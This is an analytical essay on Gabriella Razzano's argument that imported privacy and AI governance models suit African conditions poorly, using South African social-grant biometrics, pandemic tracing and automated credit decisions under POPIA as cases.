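# Gabriella Razzano's critique of imported AI governance models for Africa

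## Who Razzano is and which foreign rules are at issue

Gabriella Razzano is a South African lawyer and researcher who writes about privacy, data and artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. Razzano argues that much law and policy on these subjects rests on assumptions that often fail in African conditions: that people can refuse to hand over their data, that they bargain as equals with whoever collects it, and that a regulator has the means to help them when something goes wrong. African governments often take on these assumptions through an imported model, meaning a law, set of principles or policy template that a country adopts from elsewhere with little change.

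### Career and main texts

According to *Book review* from the South African research institute MISTRA, Razzano studied law at the University of Cape Town and clerked for Justice Zak Yacoob at the Constitutional Court, the country's highest court. Razzano later ran the Open Democracy Advice Centre, a legal non-profit, and co-founded and now directs OpenUp, a Cape Town civic technology organisation. Between these roles, Razzano was a senior research fellow at the think tank Research ICT Africa, working on data governance, digital identity and the regulation of digital economies in southern Africa, according to *Gabriella Razzano* from Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity.

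Razzano has also helped to write rules. WISER's *Gabriella Razzano*, a profile from a research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, lists contributions to three regional texts:

- the African Model Law on Access to Information, a template that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2013 for national parliaments to adapt;
- the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, which civil society groups launched in 2014;
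- the African Union's Data Policy Framework of 2022.

Razzano helped to draft a model law, which is meant to be copied, at least in part. She can hardly object to shared templates as such, so her objection has to be about what they contain and who they are written for.

The main texts are short policy papers and case studies, most by Razzano alone. Her contributor page on Africa Portal, a research repository, gives exact dates for several.

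- 2020, co-authored: a chapter on mobile phone data in South African contact tracing, with Alison Gillwald, Andrew Rens and Anri van der Spuy, which LSE's *Anri Van der Spuy* lists under the book *Data Justice and Covid-19*.
- October 2020, alone: Razzano's *The public-private* (2020), a policy brief on who answers for people's rights when a company delivers a public service.
- November 2020, alone: Razzano's *Digital hegemonies for COVID-19* (2020), an essay on South Africa's response to the pandemic.
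- February 2021, alone: Razzano's *Understanding the theory of collective rights* (2021), a concept note on why individual choice makes a poor foundation for data protection. Its header gives February 2020, but it cites texts from November 2020, and the publisher dates it to 2021.
- June 2021, alone: Razzano's *AI4D* (2021), a policy paper on digital and biometric identity with case studies from Ghana and South Africa.
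- October 2021, alone: a case study of digital identity in South Africa, part of a ten-country project.
- 2024, alone: Razzano's *AI and Exclusion in Public Digital Systems* (2024), which draws lessons for AI policy from two South African public projects involving payments.
- December 2024, co-authored: Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues' *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024), a journal article on twelve countries with six authors, Razzano last among them.
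- Undated, alone: Razzano's *Beneficial Visibility*, a think piece on women and social grants whose newest references come from late 2024.

### The American idea of privacy

The oldest import is the idea of a "right to be let alone", which two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, defended in an 1890 *Harvard Law Review* article. They were concerned about newspapers and portable cameras, and wanted courts to let people sue those who exposed their private lives. In 1928, as a US Supreme Court justice, Brandeis used the same phrase to argue against government wiretapping. The idea therefore requires a state to let people bring privacy complaints to court and to keep its own officials out of people's private affairs. It has no force of law in any African country, but spreads through judgments, textbooks and habits of thought.

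Razzano traces this way of thinking to physical space and private property, and finds a similar picture in South African case law. In *Bernstein v Bester* (1996), the Constitutional Court placed privacy on a continuum, with an intimate core at one end that no public authority may enter. Once a person forms relationships outside that core, their conduct acquires a social dimension and the state may limit their privacy. Razzano objects that this ties privacy to place and to the individual, when the home has not always been a place of freedom for women.

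South African common law offers another starting point, which Razzano wants to build on. It ties privacy to *dignitas*, a person's innate dignity. But dignity does not clearly separate African law from foreign law. CIPIT's *The Muddle that is Africa and Privacy*, from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, points out that dignity is also at the core of European privacy law, and that this overlaps with both the South African constitutional principle and African communal ethics. On this point, the European tradition is closer to Razzano's than the American one is.

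### European data protection law and the EU AI Act

European law has had the most direct influence on African statutes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, governs almost any handling of information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use the data. People may see their data, correct it and in some cases have it erased. Each member state must maintain an independent supervisory authority and give it the staff, money and premises to do its work. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

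These rules do not bind African states, but they do bind African companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The GDPR also influences governments through trade. Personal data may flow freely from the EU to a country whose protection the European Commission finds adequate, while companies elsewhere must rely on special contracts and other safeguards. A government that hopes for such a finding has good reason to write a law that the Commission will accept.

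South Africa's general data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), dates from 2013, before the GDPR, but its drafters drew on the European directive that the GDPR replaced. Razzano mentions the GDPR and POPIA together as laws that restrict automated decisions based on personal data, and does not object to the European origin of such rules. *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights* makes a more general criticism, that the idea of a consumer trading data for a service has shaped data protection legislation, even though such legislation also covers citizens dealing with the state.

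The EU AI Act came later, entering into force in August 2024, and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as certain forms of social scoring, and attaching duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or in deciding who receives public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Member states must appoint authorities with enough technical expertise to enforce these rules. The Act does not bind African states either, but it does cover African developers who sell a system in the EU or whose system's output is used there. Razzano's 2020 and 2021 papers appeared before the Act became law, and the later *Beneficial Visibility* argues from South African and American privacy law, so none of these texts should be read as a verdict on the Act.

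### Principles from the OECD and UNESCO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries with no African member, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that respects human rights, works safely, can be understood and challenged by people, and has someone accountable for it. Governments that sign up also agree to invest in research, skills and a suitable policy environment. This is a political commitment that no court enforces. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up, and Egypt has done so.

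UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has a stronger claim to speak for African governments because they are members. Its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The text is broader than the OECD's and covers areas including gender, culture, education and the environment. It recommends that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and UNESCO provides a method for countries to review their own readiness. Unlike a treaty, the Recommendation is not legally binding.

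Non-binding instruments can still shape binding law. A ministry that has to produce an AI strategy with few specialist staff can take headings and vocabulary from these texts, and often gets outside help with using them. Plantinga and colleagues, including Razzano, themselves used the UNESCO Recommendation to organise their study of existing African law.

### How a rule travels: Nigeria in 2019

Nigeria, which is not one of Razzano's examples, borrowed from European rules. In January 2019, eight months after the GDPR began to apply, the country's National Information Technology Development Agency issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation. The regulation adopted the European roles of "data subject" and "data controller", most of the European legal grounds for using data, and rights of access, correction and deletion. Its definition of consent follows the GDPR almost word for word, and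 both texts require consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

The Nigerian regulation's penalties also resemble the GDPR's. For less serious breaches, the GDPR sets a ceiling of 2 per cent of worldwide turnover or 10 million euros. For organisations dealing with more than 10,000 people, the Nigerian regulation set 2 per cent of annual gross revenue or 10 million naira, which was then worth roughly 30,000 US dollars.

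Nigeria copied the GDPR's definitions almost unchanged but did not adopt the independent regulator that enforces them in Europe. It had to improvise, leaving enforcement to the agency that had issued the regulation, a government body whose main job was to promote information technology. To extend its reach, the agency licensed private firms to audit organisations and help them comply, an arrangement with no close counterpart in the GDPR. Nigeria did not pass a full data protection act and set up a dedicated commission until 2023.

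The case supports Razzano's argument about enforcement better than her argument about definitions. It shows how easily a rule can require more than the body meant to enforce it can do. Showing that the European definitions were wrong for Nigerians would take evidence about how people there give consent and what happens when they refuse, which the case does not provide.

### The African Union's strategy

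The African Union responded to all these models with its Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. The strategy urges member states to use AI for development, build skills and infrastructure, attract investment, limit the risks and cooperate with one another. It runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance bodies, writing national strategies, and finding money and trained people. The second phase, from 2028, is for the main projects.

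The strategy creates no legal duties. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes it as a call to action to member states and names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries with national AI policies. South Africa published a draft policy in April 2026 and soon withdrew it. Binding continental rules are found in the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data, which came into force in 2023 for the states that had ratified it.

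*Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, from the international non-profit Partnership on AI, presents both the strategy and the African Union's Data Policy Framework, one of the texts Razzano worked on, as guides to the continent's approach. *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment* (2026), an essay on the South African draft, distinguishes a strategy, which sets direction, from a policy, which allocates authority and provides the basis for enforcement. Most African instruments are strategies, so many governments have yet to choose the rules they will enforce, and an argument about imported assumptions can still affect their choice.

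### The terms Razzano works with

The term "data justice" comes from the legal scholar Linnet Taylor, who defines it as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" through the data they produce (quoted in De Bengy Puyvallée, 2020, *Book review*). It covers the harm a database can do by exposing people and the harm it can do by leaving them out, as when someone without identity papers cannot claim a grant.

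Collective rights, which a group or people holds alongside the rights of each person, have an unusually firm place in African law. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 gives peoples rights to development, to their natural resources and to a satisfactory environment, but it contains no right to privacy. *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights* reports the usual explanation, that the framers thought privacy promoted individualism and was at odds with communal societies. Razzano instead proposes to emphasise the collective side of privacy, because data about one person often reveals something about relatives, neighbours or fellow refugees.

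The ethical support for that move is ubuntu, a southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. Razzano takes its application to data from Sabelo Mhlambi, who has written on ubuntu as a framework for governing AI. On this reading, privacy still matters under ubuntu because people become who they are in relation to others, and controlling what others know is part of those relations. This general principle does not settle what a regulator should do when a community wants to share data that one of its members wants to withhold.

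State capacity means the staff, money, skills and authority a government has to make and enforce rules. Parliament passed POPIA, for example, in 2013, but its main provisions took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply. In 2021 Razzano described POPIA's regulator as short of resources, and found that public bodies relied on private firms for digital systems they could not build themselves.

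### What Razzano claims

Razzano comes closest to arguing against imported governance models in *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights*, with a warning about "atypical perspectives that exclude African realities in their design". The warning is about the thinking behind rules, not foreign technology. Many of the African identity projects using AI that Razzano surveyed ran on domestic technology, contrary to the common story that it is imported from the United States and China.

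The remedies are also fairly conventional. *The public-private* relies on South Africa's Constitution and international human rights law to hold companies accountable when they deliver public services. The 2021 concept note supports data protection authorities as a place to seek redress. The identity paper from the same year takes human rights standards as its guiding objective and calls sound data governance "necessary (but insufficient)" for good AI.

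Razzano argues that privacy and AI rules for African countries should start from what public institutions can enforce and from the conditions in which people there give up their data, often with little power to refuse and with consequences for whole groups. Rules that presume free individual choice and a strong regulator will leave many people unprotected. Razzano still relies on human rights, data protection law and international norms.

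## Why individual consent fails people who depend on the state

People often say they value their privacy and then give up personal data for very little, such as a social network account. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. In *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights*, Razzano argues that it looks like a paradox only if everyone who hands over data is like a customer choosing between shops. That description does not fit South Africans who claim social grants, which are monthly state payments mainly to elderly and disabled people and to poor people raising children.

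### The privacy paradox and its assumptions

Razzano takes the paradox from the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, who describes two versions of it. In the first, behaviour shows what people really want, so anyone who trades data for a small reward must value privacy little. In the second, people's concern for privacy is sincere and their behaviour is irrational. Solove rejects both because a decision about one piece of data in one setting reveals little about a person's general attitude to privacy, and people keep many protections after they share something. He blames "privacy self-management", which leaves each person to read the notices and give or refuse consent, one organisation at a time.

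Razzano also questions the assumptions behind both versions of the paradox. They assume that people can refuse, since a decision can be called irrational only if the person had a workable alternative, and that the two sides bargain as equals. Because they weigh only what the individual gains and loses, they also assume that harm stops with that individual and that individual remedies are therefore enough.

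### How the state enrolled 18.9 million people

After apartheid, South Africa inherited fourteen welfare systems, each with its own rules. Donovan (2013), in *The Biometric Imaginary*, used official documents and nearly a dozen interviews to explain why officials turned to biometrics, the identification of people by bodily features such as fingerprints. Officials wanted to treat every citizen the same, check identity without relying on a clerk's judgement, and stop fraud and corruption, which by one estimate took about a tenth of the 11.5 billion rand paid out in 1995–96.

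In 1996, a government committee led by Frank Chikane, an adviser to Thabo Mbeki, doubted whether biometrics would help. A trial in the Cape had enrolled 190,000 recipients and flagged 1,040 as possible duplicates. Officials investigated 254 of these and confirmed 32. The system reportedly cost 1.9 million rand a month in the Western Cape, while removing the 32 duplicates saved 16,500 rand a month. The committee's objections were practical, and it accepted that a single national system might work.

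The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) set up such a system in 2012 through a contract with Cash Paymaster Services, a subsidiary of the payments company Net1. For about a year and a half from March 2012, recipients queued at government facilities to be photographed and to give a full set of fingerprints and a voice recording. A court challenge to the contract succeeded in 2013, but SASSA did not take over distribution until 2018, with the Post Office as its partner.

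Donovan, citing SASSA, reports that 18.9 million people were enrolled, nearly 40 per cent of the population. Razzano quotes Donovan's sentence in *Beneficial Visibility*, but the footnote wrongly credits Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article. The figure is sound, though Net1, which had an obvious interest in a large number, later gave a higher one. In Biometric Update's *Net1 recoups additional implementation costs from SASSA for biometric registrations*, the company counted 21 million re-registered beneficiaries and put the saving from cancelled grants at 3 billion rand a year.

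### Whether recipients could refuse

No law required anyone to claim a grant, but recipients who refused to enrol risked losing the money. Enrolment was therefore effectively mandatory for the households that depended on grants, which were 45.2 per cent of all households in 2018, according to the national statistics that Razzano cites.

The pressure to enrol has since grown. In May 2025 SASSA began compulsory biometric checks for recipients without a standard South African identity number (Damons, *Compulsory biometric tests for some Sassa beneficiaries*, 2025). That September it extended enrolment to its local offices across the country, and 42,000 people enrolled in just over two weeks (SAnews, *SASSA beneficiaries take up biometric enrolment campaign*, 2025). TechCentral's headline, *Fingerprints, facial scans now mandatory for Sassa grants*, suggests that recipients have little choice.

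Razzano is clearly right about the first assumption, but this is a weaker objection to data protection law than it may seem. POPIA, like the GDPR, lets a public body use personal data to carry out a legal duty without asking for consent, so a grants agency need not pretend that recipients agreed. POPIA also could not have governed the 2012 enrolment, because Parliament had not yet passed it. Razzano's objection still holds in one respect, because a recipient whose consent is legally unnecessary has even less say than one who signs a form under pressure.

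During South Africa's pandemic response, the same thing happened to people who were not claiming anything. Regulations of April 2020 let the health authorities obtain location data from phone companies, without a court order, on anyone they reasonably suspected of having COVID-19 or of having met someone who did. Singapore had instead offered a voluntary tracing app, but Razzano noted in *Privacy and the pandemic* that only about 20 per cent of the population took it up. One study had estimated that such systems needed 65 per cent uptake. Fear of surveillance was the main reason people refused the app.

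The South African regulations included safeguards. A former Constitutional Court judge, Kate O'Regan, received weekly reports, though these did not automatically give her access to the database. People whose data the state had collected would be told within six weeks of the emergency ending. But the regulations mentioned neither POPIA nor its regulator. Razzano proposed applying the existing human rights tests of whether a measure has a basis in law and is proportionate to its purpose, which a court can do whether or not anyone has consented.

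In *Digital Hegemonies for COVID-19*, Razzano concluded more harshly that the government had sought sweeping powers it could not use well and had deferred to large technology companies. The charge of deference is harder to assess. Google and Apple required tracing apps built on their shared system to keep data on the user's phone, and many governments tried to change their designs to comply. The two foreign companies were in effect setting public health policy, but they were also requiring more privacy than governments with central databases had planned to give.

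### Whether the two sides bargained as equals

As evidence of unequal bargaining, Razzano cites a survey in which fewer than 20 per cent of South African internet users said they used online government services. Razzano infers that few people are used to dealing with the state online by choice. That is plausible, but the figure could also mean that the services were poor or that people preferred to visit an office. Razzano's stronger argument draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that a right is worth little to someone without the means to use it. To object to how SASSA handles a fingerprint, a recipient must know about the problem, be able to afford the trip or the mobile data needed to complain, and get by if payments are interrupted.

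Events after enrolment are better evidence than the survey. Companies in the Net1 group sold loans and other products to people whose grants their sister company paid out, and recipients complained of deductions they had not understood. In *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development* (2017), the Constitutional Court had to let the payment contract continue for another year because SASSA had nothing to replace it. The court ordered that the contract prevent anyone from inviting recipients to "opt in" to sharing confidential information for marketing, which removed a choice recipients formally had.

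The case supports Razzano's view that a consent form offers little protection to someone who cannot refuse. It also shows that a court can act on that view by using ordinary public law to restrict what the stronger side may ask for. Black Sash, the human rights organisation that brought the case, had welcomed the move to biometrics in 2012, which suggests that even a well-informed advocate for recipients did not foresee how others would use their position.

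### Whether harm stops with the individual

The third assumption fails for a different reason. Razzano quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares data privacy to clean air, a public good that millions of separate choices cannot protect. Tufekci was writing in 2018 about Strava, a fitness app whose published map of exercise routes had revealed the locations of military bases, although each user had shared only their own routes. Razzano's own example is the registration of refugees and migrants.

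The grants database creates a similar risk because it identifies millions of people as poor and as receiving a regular payment that a lender could collect from. A recipient who keeps every detail private is still exposed if lenders learn from other people's records where grant recipients live and when they are paid. But much of the harm in the grants case fell on individuals, through deductions or missing payments, and they needed individual remedies. Razzano accepts this and recommends access to data protection authorities alongside collective mechanisms.

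### The harm of being invisible

Razzano does not conclude from this that the state should collect less data. Under apartheid the state excluded most South Africans from its protection, and for years afterwards a lack of identity documents was one of the main barriers to getting a grant. People with that history may have good reason to accept a fingerprint scanner. An outside researcher might mistake their wish to be recognised by the state for carelessness about privacy.

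Razzano adds that South African privacy law protects people against the use of false information about them as well as true information. A wrong record can therefore violate someone's privacy even if nobody has seen more than they should. This matters for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in 2020 for people without income and now pays to about 9 million people. An automated system checks applicants against other databases. One applicant told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that dealing with the system was "like shouting into an empty room and only hearing your echo". A High Court found some of the grant's rules unconstitutional, and the government is trying to overturn the ruling. According to an account of the case in the technology magazine Stuff, the databases are outdated and full of errors, and may have excluded millions of unemployed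 people who qualified.

Polity's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) treats the case as a warning about AI. Matching a name against a list is hardly advanced AI, but the example fits Razzano's argument in *AI and Exclusion in Public Digital Systems* that speculation about the future after ChatGPT distracts from lessons already learned from Africa's existing digital systems. The paper draws its lessons from two South African public projects that involve payments, because money makes each party's interests easier to see. If a simple database check can wrongly turn away people who qualify, a more complex model trained on the same records will not fix the problem by itself.

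### Beneficial visibility

In *Beneficial Visibility*, Razzano combines these two concerns, being exposed and being left out, into one aim. People and communities should control how visible they are in data, and should have to be only as visible as real benefits require. The paper applies this to women, who handle most dealings with the grants system.

Razzano's claim that 97 per cent of beneficiaries of the traditional grants are women is wrong as it stands. According to The Citizen's *More than 19 million non-SRD Sassa social grants paid out*, 13.2 million of the 19.1 million grants paid each month in 2023/24, excluding the Social Relief of Distress grant, were for children. The 97 per cent figure is impossible unless nearly all those children were girls. It probably refers to the adults who collect the Child Support Grant on a child's behalf. *South African Early Childhood Review 2024*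 (Hall, Almeleh and colleagues) reports that over 90 per cent of these adults are women. That is enough for Razzano's argument, since these women queue and give their fingerprints even when the money is for a child.

The pandemic grant's first rules barred anyone who already received another grant, which excluded women collecting child support. Two in three recipients were men, although women made up two-thirds of those who lost work between February and April 2020. The government did pay a top-up on child support. Razzano uses the grant to show why digital reform must consider women, but the cause was an eligibility rule. A woman with complete control over her data would still have been ineligible, and would have needed a say in the rule to change that.

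Razzano bases the legal argument on dignity. The inner sphere of privacy protected in *Bernstein v Bester* is of little use to someone whose fingerprints are in a government database. Razzano cites *NM v Smith* (2007), in which the Constitutional Court found for three women after a politician's biography named them as HIV-positive without their consent. The disclosure harmed their standing among other people, and the harm would have been the same wherever the information had been kept.

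Ubuntu extends this from the individual to the group, but it also gives reasons for protecting individuals from statistical generalisations. Razzano quotes Sabelo Mhlambi's objection that models deny a person's individuality when they combine data about many other people and apply the resulting generalisation to that person. The objection would apply to an automated system that refuses someone a grant because they resemble people who did not qualify.

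POPIA already contains a rule of minimisation, which says that an organisation may process only the information it needs for its stated purpose. Razzano finds this insufficient because it puts a duty on the organisation without putting the person's interests at the centre. SASSA could collect exactly the fingerprints it needs to verify identity, and so comply, while the recipient waits months for a payment. Beneficial visibility asks whether the recipient got anything in return. Razzano sets four conditions for any mechanism that is meant to achieve it:

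- it serves both individual and collective interests;
- people can grant permission and also withdraw it;
- people have enough accessible information to take part knowingly, and the promised benefits actually reach them;
- ideally, people have a say in what the system does, as well as in whether they join it.

Withdrawal is the hardest of the four conditions to apply to grants. An agency cannot pay someone it cannot identify, so a recipient who withdraws completely gives up the money. The condition makes more sense for secondary uses, such as passing records to a bank or a research institute. Razzano concedes that perhaps no single mechanism can meet all four conditions.

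### How a data trust might work for a grant recipient

Razzano most often suggests a data trust, in which trustees manage data, or rights over it, on behalf of the people it concerns. The law obliges trustees to act in those people's interests. Razzano says a trust could check that data processing follows the law and could negotiate benefits for its members. She also says that education and individual permission should come first.

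A mother claiming child support might authorise the trust to exercise her rights over her grant records, after someone explains the arrangement to her. SASSA would still use her fingerprints to pay her. If a lender asked for recipients' contact details and payment dates, the trustees would refuse. If a university wanted records for a study of child nutrition, they would agree on condition that the university removed names and reported its findings to the communities concerned. If thousands of members lost payments because of the same database error, the trustees would take it up for all of them, so that no member had to prove it alone.

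Razzano does not report a trial of such a trust with grant recipients, and it would face obvious difficulties. SASSA has its own legal powers and does not need to negotiate. Someone must pay the trustees, and if the government pays them, they may not want to confront it. A trust also needs members who understand it, and many recipients cannot find out why a payment failed.

*Beyond Digital Displacement* (2025), a working paper from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, examined the Social Relief of Distress grant and found tension between the constitutional right to social security and reforms aimed at efficiency. According to Biometric Update's *Digitization of South Africa's social protection system undermines constitutional rights*, its recommendations include writing digital rights into social protection law and supporting civil society groups that monitor the system. Neither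 requires a new kind of institution, and the Black Sash litigation shows that the second can work.

The evidence for beneficial visibility is also thin. Razzano started from storytelling exercises in 2023 with four workers in insecure jobs, including a sex worker and a domestic worker, then added published research on the grants. Four people's accounts can suggest an idea, but they cannot show that most recipients want this kind of control or would choose it over a larger grant or a shorter queue.

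### Disputes over ubuntu and African privacy

Writers disagree about what ubuntu means, and whether it can guide a regulator depends partly on its meaning. Jimoh (2024), in *The quest for information privacy in Africa*, cites a historical study that found at least 32 different words used to describe ubuntu since 1846. The values they name, such as kindness and dignity, are also found in European and Asian thought. A regulator can't use such a list to decide how long SASSA may keep a voice recording. Razzano mostly uses ubuntu to explain why privacy has a collective side, which is probably as much as it can support, and takes the detailed rules from elsewhere.

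Scholars also disagree about whether privacy came to Africa from outside. Alex Makulilo, a scholar of African data protection law, holds that it did. Kinfe Yilma disputed this in 2017 and said the drafters of the African Charter had probably left privacy out by oversight. Makulilo objected that Yilma named no African society that had practised privacy independently of the West. Jimoh offers the Yoruba of what is now south-western Nigeria as an example. In the traditional Yoruba compound, families shared a courtyard and veranda, but walls divided their rooms. The Yoruba also sent messages by *àroko*, packages of symbolic objects that only people who knew the code could read.

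The walls show that families wanted some seclusion, which falls short of a right to control information. *Àroko* is closer, since it kept information within a group, and Jimoh suggests that it might count today as collective privacy. Razzano's argument does not depend on Makulilo being right, since the concept note uses ubuntu to argue for adapting privacy. If Jimoh is correct, that argument becomes easier to make, because collective privacy would have African precedents. Critics would then find it harder to describe privacy itself as an import and would have to direct their criticism at its individualistic version.

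Razzano's own feminist sources argue that the law's respect for the private home has often shielded men who abused women there. Collective control can shield abusers too. If local leaders or heads of household speak for the group, they could agree to share records that reveal where a woman hiding from a violent partner collects her grant. The first two conditions give some protection, since a mechanism has to serve individual interests and allow withdrawal. But Razzano does not say who prevails when the individual and the group disagree. When information could put someone in danger, the safest rule would be to let that person refuse to share it even if the group agrees, which would bring back individual consent as a veto.

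## Why AI rules should build on existing African law

In the Black Sash case, the Constitutional Court protected grant recipients with ordinary public law and needed no special statute on biometrics. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, by Plantinga and colleagues, similarly argues that African governments already have laws, regulators and experience that apply to automated systems, and should find out what these can do before creating new laws or regulators.

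Plantinga wrote the article with Shilongo, Mudongo, Umubyeyi, Gastrow and Razzano. Plantinga and Shilongo designed the study, and Razzano was one of five who wrote the first draft. The argument fits Razzano's own work on older digital systems, but it is the joint work of all six.

### How treating AI as exceptional can go wrong

Razzano criticizes AI exceptionalism, the treatment of AI as so different from earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. A government that sees AI this way writes a national AI strategy, usually in its ministry of information technology, and appoints a council to advise on it. The council's work overlaps with that of the regulators for data protection, competition, consumer protection and banking, so two offices need staff for the same job.

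Few officials know the technology well, so the ministry turns to consultants and donors, and a small group of specialists and companies gains most of the influence. Nobody consults the officials who have dealt with automated decisions for years. Some of their knowledge is lost anyway when they change jobs or an election changes a committee's membership.

The authors also blame the way governments write about AI. Mauritius's strategy describes systems that can "learn, reason and decide" at close to human level. Egypt's strategy has a category of uses in which AI decides and a human implements, such as finding leaks in pipelines. The authors worry that such language makes local officials feel they have little control over the technology. The pipeline example supports their concern, since the pipeline's operator is responsible for leaks whether an engineer or a statistical model spots them.

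Most of this causal argument relies on earlier research, and the authors describe the consequences as risks. Their own study examines only the last step, whether relevant law already exists. They also concede that it is hard to say how far AI should be treated as a special case.

### The twelve-country review

The authors reviewed policy documents, legislation and government websites from Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, where their research partners mostly worked. They added Benin and Egypt to include at least one country each from West and North Africa. Most of the documents dated from 2018 to 2023, and they included drafts as well as enacted laws. The authors searched for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, then read the relevant documents more closely. They sorted the results by the policy areas of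 the UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics.

The inventory covers what governments have written down, except in the health sector. It leaves out court decisions and any evidence of whether governments had carried out their policies.

### What existing law already covers

The most developed rules concern electronic transactions. Governments passed them to make emails and electronic signatures legally valid, but they also had to decide what happens when no person is involved. Under Botswana's 2014 Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, an automated system can form a contract with a person or with another automated system. The law attributes a message from such a system to whoever had it programmed, unless someone proves the system did not carry out its programming properly.

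That rule is useful for AI because it stops a company from blaming its software. The exception is harder to apply. When a system follows fixed rules, a court can compare what it did with what its programmers wrote, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from data, so there may be no written instruction to compare its output with.

Data protection law deals with automated decisions more directly. Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. Rwanda's law of the same year specifically covers profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict, for example, someone's work performance, health or movements. The authors consider this closer to how current AI works.

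When the state makes the decision, administrative law applies too. South Africa's Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 requires lawful, reasonable and fair procedures and gives people a right to written reasons when a decision harms their rights. An agency that cannot explain its system will struggle to give those reasons. CIPIT (2023) argues that administrative law applies to a Kenyan affordable housing project that uses automated creditworthiness checks. Allocating the houses is an administrative decision, so the algorithm must also satisfy constitutional rules against discrimination.

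The authors expect much of the practical work to happen sector by sector, an approach South Africa's government also took in 2026. Many African banks practise model risk management, which means they check the models they use for lending and other decisions and monitor them for errors. International rules adopted after the financial crisis encouraged this. Banks therefore have staff who know how to question a model, and other sectors could learn from them. But the practice is mainly meant to protect the bank from losses, so a model that accurately turns away poor applicants may pass every check.

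Environmental impact assessment offers more to the people affected. South African rules require a developer to be open about the method used to predict a project's effects, and let people who disagree make representations to the authorities. A separate code lists approved models for predicting how air pollution spreads. A government could require much the same before an agency deploys an AI system. Existing procedures can be flawed, though, and the authors cite research that found biases in two scoring tools widely used for these assessments in French-speaking Africa.

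In Namibia, a 1996 law lets communities form conservancies, each with a committee that manages wildlife and other resources and makes sure members benefit and know their rights. In an earlier commentary, Shilongo suggested that a community data committee could deal with technology companies in the same way. This resembles Razzano's data trust, with the advantage that Namibians have run conservancy committees for decades. But a data committee might have less bargaining power than a conservancy, because a safari company needs access to a particular piece of land, while a technology company may be able to buy similar data elsewhere.

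### A loan refused by an automated score

Suppose a woman in Soweto applies for a loan through her bank's app. A credit bureau supplies a score, the bank's software compares it with a cut-off, and the app rejects the application within seconds. Several South African laws and codes apply to her case.

She would probably start with the National Credit Act. The *National Credit Act, 2005* (acts.co.za, 2005) requires a lender to give her the "dominant reason" for the refusal in writing if she asks. If the reason is a bad credit record, the lender must also name the bureau that supplied it, and she can challenge errors in the record. This helps if someone else's unpaid debt appears under her name, but much less if the record is accurate and she wants to know why it produced such a low score, since "low credit score" may be all the lender has to tell her.

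The Act lets lenders refuse customers on reasonable commercial grounds and choose their own scoring models, as long as the models do not sort people on grounds of unfair discrimination that the Constitution prohibits. The models they use to check whether someone can afford a loan must also give a "fair and objective" assessment. But an applicant who sees only her own refusal has almost no way to show that a model discriminates.

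Section 71 of POPIA goes further. It prohibits decisions that have legal consequences for someone, or affect them substantially, if they are based solely on automated processing meant to profile that person, including their creditworthiness. It has exceptions for decisions connected with a contract and for decisions covered by a law or code of conduct with suitable safeguards. The contract exception applies if the person got what they asked for, which this applicant did not, or if the company took appropriate measures to protect them. Those measures must let the applicant make representations and give her enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so.

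Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, points out that Section 71 contains no explicit right to an explanation, so it is unclear whether the bank must explain her particular result or only how its system works in general. Novazi also points out that the word "solely" makes the section easy to evade, because if an employee clicks "approve" on each of the software's refusals, the bank can say that a human made the decision. Section 71 also lacks the right to human intervention found in Zambia's law, so the bank could arguably let software process her objection as well.

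The banking industry has a code of conduct under POPIA, in force since November 2022. Plantinga and colleagues report that, in this code, banks acknowledge using automated decisions to profile customers and make commitments on transparency and complaints. The Information Regulator (2022) stated that breaking such a code counts as breaking POPIA's conditions for lawful processing.

Banking Association South Africa's *Annual Regulatory Report* (2026) gives some evidence of how the banking code works. It covers 12 privacy complaints that the National Financial Ombud, an independent dispute service, closed in 2025–26. They took 78 days on average, and three ended in the customer's favour. In one case the bank apologised and paid 5,000 rand. The complaints' themes included disclosure to third parties, wrong contact details and marketing, but not automated decisions.

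The association concludes that there were no systemic problems, based partly on signed statements by 26 banks that they had considered their duties. Twelve complaints are too few to conclude much from. Customers may be satisfied, or they may not know that software refused them or that they could object. The code also provides for an independent adjudicator, who would hold private hearings in Johannesburg, according to Creamer Media's *Code of conduct of the Banking Association of South Africa finally approved* (2022). The association appointed no adjudicator during the year because no case required one. Private hearings would do little to show other applicants how to challenge a score.

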